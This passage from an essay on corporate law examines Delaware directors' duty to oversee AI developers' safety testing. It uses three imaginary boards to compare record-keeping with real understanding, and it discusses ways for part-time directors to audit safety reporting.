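Those who think the duty is too weak can point out that none of the modern suits Shapira discusses had ended in a judgment against directors when he wrote. Damages may also be limited, since judges and scholars have long suggested that directors who let a company profit from breaking the law owe only its net loss. If an AI developer earned an extra $900 million by releasing a model illegally early, then paid $700 million in settlements, it would still have made $200 million, so its directors would owe nothing. Shapira considers this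 rule bad policy because it would give stockholders no reason to sue over profitable lawbreaking. Without the rule, though, stockholders might keep the profits and recover the losses too. He mentions a proposal to put the damages into a fund for the people the company harmed.

The two complaints are compatible. Directors can worry enough about a suit to improve their records but, because such suits are hard to win, not enough to study the underlying risk.

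### Three imaginary boards

Alder, Birch and Cedar are imaginary AI developers, all incorporated in Delaware with exculpation clauses in their charters. Each has made a legally binding promise to repeat its hacking tests after every major model update. At each company, engineers release an update without repeating the tests, and managers do not tell the board. Criminals then use the updated model to shut down a city's power grid, and the company pays $1.5 billion to settle claims.

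Alder's directors understand the risk. Most are former security researchers who speak to the company's testers every week and know what the tests can miss. But the board has no safety committee, no regular time for safety on its agenda and no minutes on the subject. A stockholder's complaint would look much like Marchand's and would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The court might order Alder to produce the "functional equivalent" of the missing minutes, such as the directors' emails. These could show how hard the directors had tried, but the judge would read them in the stockholder's favour at this stage. The directors would probably win at trial, because directors who question testers every week are not knowingly neglecting their duty.

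Birch's directors keep full records without understanding them. Their safety committee meets every month and receives 200 pages of material, and the minutes say that members "discussed the report and asked questions". A table near the end gives the date of the last hacking test, 3 May, and of the last update, 20 June. No director realises that the update made the old results unreliable or that the law required a new test. A court would almost certainly dismiss the stockholder's suit, because the board had a reporting system and the dates are poor evidence that these directors knowingly ignored anything.

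Cedar's directors are not specialists either, but they hire and rely on an experienced outside tester. They meet her without managers in the room and ask what could make her results wrong. She says a major update could. The minutes record her answer, and the board orders managers to report each update with the date of its new test. If the attack came before the next report, Cedar's directors should win as easily as Birch's, with section 141(e) as an additional defence.

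Their question exposes them to one new risk. If the next report showed an update without a test and they did nothing, a stockholder could bring a strong red-flag claim, because the expert had told them why the gap mattered. Birch's directors, who never got that explanation, could see the same two dates, do nothing, and escape liability.

Cedar is probably the safest of the three for the public. Its board has a good chance of discovering the missing test, and later directors can see from its records what the expert said. Alder's directors would be the best judges of a test result if they were shown one, but they have no routine for comparing updates with tests, and the board loses their knowledge when they leave. Birch is the most dangerous, because its monthly meetings lead everyone to think somebody is checking.

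The charge that the law rewards process over understanding is right about Alder and Birch, since the more dangerous board is better protected from a suit. Cedar's directors have both protection and understanding, so directors do not have to choose between them. But Birch's directors have almost no legal reason to become more like Cedar's, since they would get little extra protection and might learn something they then had to act on.

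### What part-time directors can judge

Birch's directors could argue in their defence that overseeing process and incentives is the right job for a part-time board. Directors who meet several times a year will never know as much as full-time researchers, and they would do badly if they tried to redo the technical work. They can instead ask who can stop a release, whether bad news reaches the top and what the company pays its staff to achieve. Some of the research that Krawiec cites supports this division of labour. One study found that culture and reward systems influenced employees' behaviour while ethics codes did not, and a board can influence culture and rewards without understanding code.

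Fairfax (2012), in *Managing Expectations*, is more pessimistic about what boards can do. Companies have become so complex, she writes, that efforts to improve oversight "may be doomed to failure", and it may be a mistake to fixate on them to prevent the next crisis. An AI developer looks like an especially hard case because its own researchers cannot fully explain how its models work. If she is right, the public should depend more on regulators and less on directors' fear of being sued. But California's SB 53 gives regulators no power to approve models before release, so for now a board may be the only body outside management that can stop a release.

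The main reply to Birch's directors is that they cannot judge a process whose subject they do not understand. Someone who does not know what a hacking test should measure cannot tell a thorough testing programme from one that just produces a lot of documents. Incentives are hard to judge for the same reason. Testers can earn a bonus for finding 50 faults by reporting trivial ones, but directors may not see this problem until someone explains it.

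The reply is right, but it does not require every director to become a researcher. Cedar's directors needed only to know that a test result can go out of date or be wrong, and to keep asking until they understood how. A part-time director can realistically learn that much, though not just by reading a summary. One or two specialists on the board would help, provided the other directors did not leave all the questions to them.

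Directors can also test a process directly. They could have an outside expert secretly plant a known fault in a model, or arrange for a required test to be skipped before a mock release, and see whether the next safety report mentions it. A director needs no technical training to check whether the report contains the warning, and having ordered the exercise would be good evidence of good faith. The exercise would still depend on an expert who knew which faults to plant, and it could not show whether the company would notice a danger nobody had thought of.
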